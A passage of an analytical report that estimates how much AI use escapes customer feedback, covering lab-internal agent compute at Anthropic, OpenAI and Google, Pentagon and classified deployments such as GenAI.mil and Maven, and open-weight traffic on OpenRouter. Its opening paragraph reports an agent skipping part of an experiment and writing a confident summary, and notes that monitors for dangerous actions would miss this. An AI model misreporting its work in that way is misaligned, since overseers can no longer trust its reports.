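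These monitors partly replace the customer who would otherwise notice bad behaviour, and they can act much faster, stopping an action before it happens. But a monitor that looks for dangerous actions probably wouldn't catch an agent that skips part of an experiment and writes a confident summary, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Redwood Research's tests. To catch this, the lab has to rely mainly on the engineer who asked for the work.

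The billion decisions also allow a rough estimate of token use. In the earlier example of a coding agent, 50 steps took 70,000 tokens if each piece of text was counted once, or about 2.2 million with cached tokens included. If each decision at Anthropic was one such step, its agents processed 1.4 trillion tokens in August by the first count and 44 trillion by the second. The second figure is about 1.4 trillion a day, half the rate of Google's internal developer tools in May. Anthropic's actual steps could be much longer or shorter than those in the example.

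### Two readings of the 12% figure

Anthropic measured its compute between 13 and 20 July and found that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work. Published accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven R&D, Anthropic's label for research carried out mainly by AI, used about 12% of R&D compute. IT之家 reports that safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. The figure gives the agents' share of R&D compute only if EconoTimes' version is correct.

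IT之家's version is more likely to be right. It reports that Anthropic called these percentages conservative for two reasons: work that improved both capability and safety did not count as safety research, and the measurement left out separate compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous use. Both reasons suggest that safety's share might be too low, but neither affects how much compute the agents used. IT之家 also published its detailed account the day after the release, while EconoTimes' short item appeared five weeks later.

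If IT之家 is right, the two percentages don't reveal how much R&D compute was AI-driven, but they do limit it. Let a be the AI-driven fraction of R&D compute, and s safety's share of the remaining R&D compute. Then

0.12a + s(1 − a) = 0.06, so a = (0.06 − s) ÷ (0.12 − s).

Safety's share of the remaining compute can't be less than zero, so *a* can't be more than 50%. Rounding could raise this limit to about 57%. There is no useful lower limit, because *a* approaches zero as *s* approaches 6%.

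Safety's 6% share is also a poor measure of effort. As Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a large safety team could have a small share.

### Whether the experiments count

IT之家's account leaves open whether compute for AI-driven R&D means only what the agents use to read and write, or also the experiments they launch. The difference could be enormous. An agent that runs on a model with a trillion weights and goes through 10 million tokens while preparing an experiment needs

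2 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

If the agent then starts a training run on 1,000 H100s for a day at 40% utilisation, the run takes 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,700 times as much. By the inclusive count, the training run accounts for nearly all of the agent's compute.

The agents' own inference is the better measure of the outside share because it is AI use in the ordinary sense, comparable with answering customers. The experiments matter because they indicate how much of a lab's capacity its agents control. An agent that uses very little inference but decides what 1,000 chips do all day could still greatly influence the next model.

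A compute log could record the agent's reading and writing separately from the training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and type of every workload, with internal inference, external inference and R&D as separate types.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's measurements, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

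Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, this is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Running time is only a loose guide to compute, because an agent uses almost no compute while it waits for a test to finish.

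OpenAI's daily spending per researcher, with a median above $600 and a 90th percentile above $7,000, is more useful. It implies a minimum average even if everyone below the median used nothing:

(0.4 × $600) + (0.1 × $7,000) = $940 a day.

At that average, 1,000 researchers would use $940,000 a day, equal to 2.6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $36 million a day. The true average could be several times higher, because the heaviest users far exceed $7,000. But OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since 2025, which would lower the percentage.

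AI use inside OpenAI has also grown quickly. OpenAI reports that the median active user in its research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These increases are for typical users, so a department's total could have grown faster or slower. Codex, the company's coding agent, now accounts for over 85% of the average OpenAI lawyer's or recruiter's output tokens.

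Google has disclosed that its internal developer tools processed 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026. Meta's leaked total of 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days is about 2 trillion a day, but it includes rivals' models. Both totals cover engineers of all kinds, many of whom presumably do no AI research.

### Why the share of code is a poor guide to compute

Labs' best-known claims about automation concern code. Accounts of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI's role in AI development, differ on the share of code AI writes. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder gives a figure of more than 90%. For Google, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code.

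These percentages can't be converted into shares of compute. Generating code takes very little compute compared with running the experiments, so a lab could have AI write all its code and still use only a few per cent of its compute to do so. A lab could also use a great deal of inference on agents that read results and plan experiments but write hardly any code.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI contributes. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which fits this view, since people still have to read the extra code.

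| Lab | Disclosure | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% or over 90% written by Claude | Code | June 2026 |
| Google | 50% of new code generated by AI | Code | 2026 |
| Anthropic | 26% led by Claude | R&D work | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agents' effort | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Inference at list price | August 2026 |
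| OpenAI | 56-fold rise for the median user in research | Output tokens | November 2025 to June 2026 |
| Google | Over 3 trillion a day in developer tools | Tokens | May 2026 |
| Meta | 60.2 trillion in 30 days, rivals' models included | Tokens | Spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | 6% of R&D compute for safety, and the disputed 12% | Compute | July 2026 |

### Comparing internal inference with external inference

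Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI R&D, including how a company divides its compute among activities. They expect that automation could shift compute towards internal inference, which means running models for the lab's own work. They consider the metric relatively straightforward for companies to track, although companies still need systems that classify how their compute is used.

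A rise in internal inference alone doesn't show automation, because everything at these companies is growing. Comparing it with external inference, which serves customers, removes much of that growth. In this invented example, a lab starts with 10,000 chips for internal inference and 100,000 for customers:

| Situation | Internal inference (chips) | External inference (chips) | Internal ÷ external |
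|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| A year later, plain growth | 30,000 | 300,000 | 0.10 |
| A year later, with automation | 90,000 | 300,000 | 0.30 |

If a lab's internal inference and customer use both tripled, the lab could truthfully announce that its internal use of AI had tripled, even though AI's role in its research had not grown relative to its business. The ratio of internal inference to customer use rises only when internal inference grows faster.

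It might seem more natural to compare the agents' inference with all R&D compute, but that could hide automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers' ideas and the compute to test them are each only as useful as the other allows. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI. A lab whose agents make its researchers more productive then has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. If agents' inference and experiments both grow fivefold, the agents' share of R&D compute stays the same even though they do far more of the work. The ratio of internal to external inference would still rise, unless customer use also grew fivefold.

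The ratio can also be misleading. It rises if customers leave, if the lab makes its public models cheaper to run while staff keep using a large unreleased one, or if the lab hires more researchers who each use AI as before. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking the number of researchers, which would help with the last problem. Their metrics also include compute's share of all R&D spending, including salaries. A November follow-up to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), makes a related comparison between agent usage and human labour costs.

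Google's internal AI use was almost certainly growing faster than its customers' use in spring 2026. According to Google's figures, internal use grew sixfold from March to May, when the ratio of tokens in its developer tools to tokens in its model APIs was about 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11. API traffic would also have had to grow sixfold in those two months for the ratio to stay the same. That is very unlikely, since Google's total traffic took a year to grow by a little under sevenfold. Some of the internal growth may have come from product engineers' enthusiasm for new tools rather than from automation of AI research.

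### Customer use against AI-driven R&D at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures can give a rough comparison between its agents and its customers. About 70% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 may have gone to R&D and about 30% to serving customers. If EconoTimes is right that AI-driven R&D used 12% of R&D compute, then

AI-driven R&D = 0.12 × 70% = 8.4% of all compute,

and customer use is 30 ÷ 8.4, or about 3.6 times as large. Counting only these two kinds of use, the agents account for 22%.

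On IT之家's more likely reading, the answer depends on safety's share of the R&D that is not AI-driven:

| Safety's share of other R&D compute | AI-driven share of R&D compute | AI-driven share of all compute | Customer use ÷ AI-driven R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 35% | 0.9 |
| 3% | 33% | 23% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 5.2% | 12% | 8% | 3.6 |
| 5.5% | 8% | 5% | 5.6 |

The estimate of 3.6 is therefore possible on either reading, but on IT之家's reading it is only one of many possible values. Raising one unknown number from 5% to 5.5% nearly doubles the answer. The first row is probably too extreme, because it would mean that AI drove all of Anthropic's safety research.

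A comparison with OpenAI gives another reason to doubt that agents' own inference took 12% of R&D compute. That share would be 8.4% of all compute, or about $9 million a day at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. At OpenAI's minimum average of $940 per researcher per day, more than 9,500 researchers would be needed to use that much. Anthropic's staff might use their agents far more heavily, or the 12% might include experiments. But the number is easiest to explain as the share of R&D compute used for safety.

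Even if EconoTimes is right, the 3.6 figure has other weaknesses. It combines a split for January to June with a measurement from July, and Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have been spending about 50% more on compute in mid-July than on average in the first half. Customer use would be 9.5 times as large as AI-driven R&D if all of the extra compute served customers, and 2.1 times as large if it all went to research.

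The 70% is also uncertain. If R&D took only 51% of spending and serving customers took 27%, customer use would be 4.4 times as large, or more once free users are counted as customers.

The calculation also applies a percentage of compute to a split of dollars. If a unit of compute cost 1.5 times as much for customers as for research, perhaps because customers' requests ran on newer chips or short-term contracts, the 30% of dollars spent on serving customers would buy only 22% of the compute. Customer use would then be 2.4 times as large as AI-driven R&D.

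A single week may not be typical either. A frontier training run can occupy a large part of a lab's chips for months and then stop. If such a run was using 40% of R&D compute in mid-July, agents that accounted for 12% of R&D compute then would account for 20% in a week without the run, assuming the freed chips sat idle or served customers. Agents might also be busiest just after a run, when there is a new model to test.

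AI-driven R&D is only part of Anthropic's internal AI use. An engineer who leads the work herself but asks Claude a question is also using AI internally, and more than 60% of the company's R&D work was at the collaboration level. The AI-driven figure may not include any of the compute Claude used for that work. The narrow definition would exclude some AI-driven use and some collaborative use, because it counts staff who use a released model as customers.

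No other lab has published the figures needed for the same calculation. Google has published token counts, not compute, and its internal count covers engineers in general. OpenAI has published spending per researcher, but not the department's total or the compute used to serve its customers. Those two figures together would give the ratio of OpenAI's internal to external inference.

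## Government and classified use

Governments buy AI from the same labs as everyone else, but secrecy can stop their complaints from reaching the labs. Government use falls into four kinds, which have different results on the four-condition test.

Many civilian agencies buy ordinary subscriptions, which makes them customers like any other, if slow ones.

Some agencies use government-only versions of commercial models on unclassified systems. The largest known example is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for office work and which now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI says that data on the platform stays inside the government's environment and that the company doesn't use it to train or improve its models. A thumbs-down from a user on the platform therefore has less effect than one from a member of the public, but because the work is unclassified, someone can still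 email OpenAI to describe the fault. Staff also have limited freedom to refuse. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling every member of the department to log in and start using it immediately. The Pentagon can still drop a model, which is enough to pass the exit test.

When AI fails on a classified network, the details are usually secret, so customer feedback mostly fails as a signal. The best-documented AI system on these networks is Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. It also runs on unclassified networks.

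Some states also build or run models themselves. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). They relied on what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. A state that trains its own model is the developer, so its staff aren't independent of the developer. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, customer feedback fails as a signal, as it does with any self-hosted model.

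| Kind of use | Weak or failed conditions | Outside customer feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | Exit is slow | No |
| Government-only version, unclassified | Signal and exit are weak | No |
| Classified deployment | Signal fails | Yes, with a possible exception for contractors |
| Model the state trained | Independence fails | Yes |
| Open-weight model the state runs | Signal fails | Yes |

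The exception concerns systems like Maven. Under the narrow definition, if a host knows about a fault, the developer counts as knowing about it too, and Palantir presumably has staff with security clearances who see how the models in Maven behave. If so, Maven is outside customer feedback only under the broad definition.

### What civilian inventories leave out

US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI use cases. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Each entry is a purpose, so one might be a trial with ten users and another a chatbot for a whole department. The inventory exempts AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses. The uses it lists are therefore mostly inside customer feedback, and it doesn't help measure government use outside that feedback.

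Figures for governments outside the United States are sparser. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for a three-month trial, which was ordinary customer use. In early 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model. This is closer to a state running its own AI, but the number of assistants is a poor measure of how much work they do. China's national token totals don't separate government from business. The EU's AI Act sets up a public register of high-risk systems, but the law doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the register will omit those systems, as the American inventory does.

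### Counting GenAI.mil's users

GenAI.mil had more than a million unique users two months after launch, according to an official War Department release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By late June, over 1.6 million people had used it, according to the CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's AI office. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gives a figure of almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

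The September figures conflict. Mazol said on the 22nd that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly count higher than Mazol's total. A weekly count can't exceed the total number of people who have ever used the platform, so Mazol was probably repeating the July number. That would also explain why growth seemed to stop for nearly three months.

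All these counts include anyone who logged in once, and the average user seems to have used the platform little. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May. That is about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or about 350,000 prompts a day across all users. Cursor's autocomplete model handles over a thousand times as many requests each day.

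Agents could change this, but it's unclear how many GenAI.mil has. The CDAO says personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in six months. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that the platform has no API access and that "I can't build agents". Perhaps the CDAO counts any saved set of instructions as an agent, while the official meant software that can act inside an inbox. The same official pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

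### Contract ceilings and actual spending

Reports of government AI contracts usually give the ceiling, the most the government may spend, often over several years. The amount it has legally committed, or obligated, can be far less. When the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, it initially obligated just under $2 million, or about 1%. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that xAI, the maker of Grok, and other AI companies also got contracts of up to $200 million.

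Even the ceilings are small compared with the labs' other business. If OpenAI had received the full $200 million in 2025, that would have been 1.5% of its revenue for the year. The known revenue totals for OpenAI and Anthropic combine all customers, so they can't replace this kind of estimate.

Palantir's contract for Maven has a higher ceiling, which passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the contract covers Palantir's software and services as well as any language models inside them, and it did not include Maven Smart System until that autumn.

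### How many tokens Maven uses

Officials have released three figures for AI use in Maven, all connected with Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day US air war against Iran in 2026:

- DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as giving 894 million tokens a day in agentic workflows during the war.
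- In a court statement filed in June, Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which C4ISRNET reports he compared to 6 million pages of text.
- Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use reached about 20 billion tokens a day "at one point", a rise of 4,425% in peak daily use.

These figures are compatible if the 20 billion covers every network on a single busy day. Later reports don't limit it to one day. Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, quoting WIRED, says the Pentagon used about 20 billion tokens a day throughout the war, and Breaking Defense's own summary can be read the same way. The 4,425% rise implies a previous peak of about 440 million tokens.

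Even the 20 billion is small by commercial standards. Google's API handled about that much every minute in May, and OpenAI's heaviest internal user averaged 30 billion a day during one week in March.

### Three ways to estimate what is hidden

Maven is only one system, and the public doesn't know how much other AI runs on classified networks. Outsiders can try to estimate the total from people, money or chips, but each method fails in a different way.

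One way to estimate Maven's token use is to multiply its number of users by tokens per user. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. Breaking Defense says a commercial power user can use 250,000 tokens a day, so 100,000 such users would use 25 billion a day. But usage per person varies enormously. The Army allotted staff at least 200,000 tokens a month on the tool Ask Sage, which is under 7,000 a day, while Meta's employees averaged 24 million a day on the leaked leaderboard.

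TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* reports that an annual pack of 100 million tokens was enough for around 200,000 per employee per month. At that rate, one pack would last about 42 people a year, so either the Army bought a great many packs or the account contains an error.

A worse problem is that software can run models without anyone typing. An agency that had a model read every message it intercepted could use far more tokens than all its analysts combined, and a count of users would not include this use.

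**Spending divided by price.** Suppose the Pentagon spent Maven's $1 billion and four lab contracts of $200 million in a single year, all of it on tokens at $2 per million. Then

$1.8 billion ÷ $2 per million = 900 trillion tokens a year,

or about 2.5 trillion a day. Real spending under these contracts must be much lower, but secret budgets could add to it, and a lower price would buy more tokens. The method breaks down altogether when the price isn't a real price. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1.

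**The capacity of classified data centres.** Secret work has to run on approved hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the data centres for the classified cloud are physically separate and that companies can't quickly convert ordinary ones. So the number of chips in them limits how many tokens they can produce. Using the earlier example of an H100 that produces 1,000 tokens a second, with a model of 100 billion weights,

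tokens per day = H100-equivalents × 86.4 million.

Maven's peak would have needed only about 230 such chips. This method is the best of the three in principle, because it covers automated use and doesn't depend on prices. But the number of chips is secret. Outsiders know mainly that it's too small for what officials want. The Inquirer describes a chip shortfall at the spy agencies, and Stanley has called compute a bottleneck.

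### An upper bound for the United States

A deliberately high estimate for US classified use in late 2026 can start from people and add an allowance for automated work. It makes three assumptions:

1. 500,000 people use AI on classified networks. This is about five times Maven's total, which may include some people who use only the unclassified version.
2. Each of them uses 2.5 million tokens every day of the year. On Maven's peak day, with between 50,000 and 100,000 users, the average was 200,000 to 400,000.
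3. Automated processing uses as much again.

The result is

500,000 × 2.5 million × 2 = 2.5 trillion tokens a day.

This matches the spending estimate only by chance, since both depend on round numbers. Google's model APIs were handling nearly 46 trillion tokens a day in October, so the bound is about 5% of one company's API traffic and would be a smaller share of all commercial use.

| Use | Billions of tokens a day | Compared with Google's APIs in October |
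|---|---|---|
| Maven, top-secret network, June 2026 | nearly 2 | 0.004% |
| Maven, peak day of the Iran war | about 20 | 0.04% |
| Upper bound, all US classified use | 2,500 | 5% |
| Google's model APIs, October 2026 | nearly 46,000 | 100% |

The assumption about tokens per person is the weakest. If half a million people with clearances used AI as heavily as Meta's staff, the same calculation would give 24 trillion tokens a day, about half of Google's API traffic. That would take around 280,000 H100s running continuously, which is hard to reconcile with officials' statements that they are short of chips. The estimate of 2.5 trillion would take about 29,000, which seems high but possible. This is only a rough check, because cached tokens would need fewer chips.

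The bound could also go out of date quickly. Mazol told the same conference in September that the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the question was how to extend AI-enabled warfighting to over three million users. The same assumptions give 15 trillion tokens a day for six times as many people.

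There may also be chips to run them. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and secure data centres under its AI Arsenal programme. The request was still before Congress in September. If the Pentagon got the full amount and paid $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, it would have 600,000. These could produce 52 trillion tokens a day, more than Google's APIs in October. Much of this capacity would go to other work, such as training models on classified data, which Mazol says the department can't do in commercial data centres. But classified use could plausibly stop being small within a few years.

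Not every data centre on a military base adds to this capacity. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the Army is offering developers long leases on land at nine bases to build commercial data centres. These data centres could serve any customer.

### Few tokens with large effects

Pentagon officials say Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Even if Maven had used 20 billion tokens a day, it would have used 58 million tokens per target. At $2 per million tokens, that is about $117, less than a software company can spend on one engineer in a day.

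Mistakes can take even less computing power. Wilkins reports that military leaders almost sent a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot invented a cargo manifest that listed nuclear weapons. Writing a false manifest might take a thousand tokens.

If the upper bound is right, an average classified token would have to matter about 18 times as much as one from Google's API customers for classified use to account for half of what matters. Based on the June figure for Maven's top-secret use, it would have to matter 23,000 times as much. A ratio of 18 is easy to believe, and 23,000 is at least arguable for tokens that help choose bombing targets. But a lot of classified work is surely summarising reports and drafting slides.

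Sources also disagree about how much of the effect was due to AI. On the war's first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at an Iranian school. Breaking Defense says the reported cause was out-of-date intelligence, while Wilkins says officials' reliance on AI led to the attack. Stanley says a human always analyses the situation. If so, these strikes would not count as consequential decisions in the earlier sense, because a person checked them first. With an average of 342 targets a day, it matters how closely anyone looked, and outsiders cannot learn that from usage data.

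### Procurement officers as customers

The government can put pressure on the makers of classified AI that few private customers could match. It is a large buyer with professional purchasing staff, and it can cancel. After Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would restrict some surveillance and weapons uses, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and began to replace its models. Vincent reports that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including all of Maven.

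Some feedback about quality also becomes public. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, so his account isn't neutral, but any developer can still learn from it. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several makes it easier to drop one that works badly.

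The case is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the Pentagon left over a disagreement about contract terms, and Michael's comments don't suggest that Claude's mistakes played a part. Leaving also took months, and there are few alternatives. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports the Justice Department's argument that only three frontier models are suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. The department was trying to protect Grok's power supply, which gave it a reason to keep that number low.

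Purchasing officers mostly can't pass on the detail a developer needs to repair a fault, such as the reproducible examples that helped Anthropic fix Claude Code. An engineer with a security clearance could examine failures on the agency's premises. If labs routinely did this, a good part of classified use would fall within customer feedback under both definitions.

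## What routing-platform statistics show about open-weight models

Use of open-weight models is easier to measure than use of classified systems, because many companies host open-weight models commercially and some of the traffic data is public. The most detailed counts come from routing platforms such as Vercel's gateway. OpenRouter, the leading one, publishes its totals every week.

### How a router handles a request

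A travel app that needs a summary of some hotel reviews can send the text to OpenRouter with the name of a model. If the model is closed, OpenRouter forwards the request to the developer or to a cloud company that sells the model. If it is open-weight, more than 20 hosts may offer the same weights, and OpenRouter can choose among them by price or speed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers buy credits in advance and pay a 5.5% fee on them.

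The platform logs the time, the model, the host, the number of input and output tokens, whether the model used a tool, and the customer's billing country. It does not log the input or output text. Multiplying the token counts by the prices per token gives the cost.

OpenRouter also guesses the task for some requests. Customers can agree to share data in return for a discount, and OpenRouter runs about 0.25% of prompts through a Google text classifier, which returns labels such as programming or role-playing games. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. Coding requests often have more than 20,000 tokens of input, so it reads only about 1% of that input. An app's standing instructions usually come first, so the label may describe the app better than the request.

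### The study of 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used these logs to study more than 100 trillion tokens. They work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of their results cover 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, but the task labels start only in May 2025.

Open-weight models handled about a third of the routing platform's tokens by late 2025. Their average share over the whole period was lower, with Chinese models at 13.0% and those from elsewhere at 13.7%. The Chinese share grew much faster, from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen models, which came second.

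About 52% of open-weight tokens were used for roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, and another 15 to 20% for programming. Chinese open-weight models were used more for technical work, with 33% of their tokens going to roleplay and 39% to programming and technology combined.

Demirer and other economists independently collected OpenRouter's public figures and found a different pattern. In their chart, the open-weight share rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falls back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1. But they write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30% throughout, which contradicts the chart. The two studies appeared in the same month and describe the same platform but disagree, so the estimate of "about a third" is probably accurate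 to within ten percentage points at best.

### OpenRouter in autumn 2026

OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. The 2026 weekly figure is 29 times the 2025 one and twice the total number of tokens the study covered.

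| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | US models | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 5 to 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 12 to 18 October | 164 | 79.2 | 17.4 | 67.5 |
| 16 to 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). TMTPost's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周居全球首位*, a Chinese news item on the mid-October figures, shows that the national totals cover only the most used models, which is why the last column is large. In November, the Chinese total covered six models and the American total three. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the tokens that week, and possibly much more.

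Counting only ranked models also makes the weekly changes unreliable. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports that Chinese models' use grew by 51% in the week to 11 October, while the platform's total grew by 3.6%. Chinese models gained about 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform gained 6 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for about 15 trillion of that gain, but some of the rest was probably existing use that entered the count when a model climbed into the ranking.

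These figures sort models by country, which only roughly indicates whether their weights are public. Two models from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, together accounted for 38% of all tokens in the November week, so the open-weight share was probably at least 38%. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models alone made up over 50% of OpenRouter's use by the summer, up from a small fraction in March.

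### Hosted use is not self-hosted use

None of this open-weight traffic is self-hosted. It all passed through companies' servers, and customers paid for most of the tokens. Hosted open-weight use is outside customer feedback only under the broad definition, and only when the developer is not also the host. When a request for a DeepSeek model goes to DeepSeek's own API, for example, DeepSeek sees the customer's traffic and can notice when it falls.

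A router's open-weight share can fall as self-hosting grows. Suppose a router handles 100 trillion tokens a week, 33 trillion of them through open-weight models. If some customers buy their own chips and move 10 trillion of those open-weight tokens onto them, the router's open-weight share falls from 33% to 26%. People are using open-weight models as much as before, but more of that use is now outside customer feedback.

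Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share on OpenRouter, but warn that these are the models people most often run themselves. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, makes the same objection. Such models run on an ordinary graphics card or even a normal processor, with free programs like Ollama and LM Studio, so their total use could have grown while their share on OpenRouter shrank.

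### Who is missing from the logs

OpenRouter's traffic is unusual even as a sample of hosted use. Aubakirova and colleagues call it "representative" in their introduction, but in their limitations section they describe it, much more accurately, as giving only a partial view.

Most of the router's customers build apps, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as "disproportionately young and startup-oriented". The researchers also find that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. A start-up that has little money and can compare every model's price will presumably choose the cheap model more often than a bank would, so the open-weight share on the router is too high as an estimate for the whole market.

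Large firms mostly buy elsewhere, which pushes the estimate in the same direction. A company that spends $20 million a year on tokens would pay OpenRouter about $1.1 million in fees, so it has good reason to contract directly with a developer or use its existing cloud provider. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, estimate that Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, was earning $5.5 billion a year in May 2026. They think at least 80 to 90% of its customers used Anthropic's models, which are closed. This differs greatly from the mix on OpenRouter, though it is a share of customers rather than tokens, and the same customers may also use open-weight models.

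Routing-platform statistics also leave out consumer apps. ChatGPT, for example, uses closed models and its traffic doesn't pass through a router, so omitting such apps again makes the open-weight share too high. DeepSeek's own app is an exception because it uses open-weight models, but it probably isn't large enough to reverse the effect.

Free offers can raise or lower the open-weight share. xAI offered its closed model Grok Code Fast 1 for free for a time in 2025, which may explain part of the fall in the open-weight share that autumn. In September 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed free versions of two open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax's M3, among the ten most used models. Together, these free versions accounted for about 9% of the top ten's tokens.

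A single launch or customer can also distort the figures. According to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026), a German-language report on China.org.cn, an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha appeared on a Wednesday in September and processed almost 14 trillion tokens in under a week, compared with 14.2 trillion for all the ranked American models together. The web version of OpenRouter's 2025 study, *State of AI*, attributes a jump in tool use in May 2025 largely to one big account.

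Regional coverage is uneven. In the 2025 study, customers billed in the United States used 47% of the tokens, those in Singapore 9%, Germany 8% and China 6%. A Chinese firm that pays through a subsidiary in Singapore would count as Singaporean. If China's share is still 6%, the router carries about 1.8 trillion tokens a day for customers billed there, or 0.4% of the 500 trillion that officials reported for the country in June. Open-weight models may well be more popular in China than elsewhere. If so, the router's open-weight share underestimates the world share because it leaves out most Chinese use. This is the only large omission that could plausibly outweigh the others.

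The public rankings also exclude requests that customers keep private. Hospitals and law firms are likely to keep their requests private, but it is hard to guess which models they use.

### How much of the market OpenRouter carries

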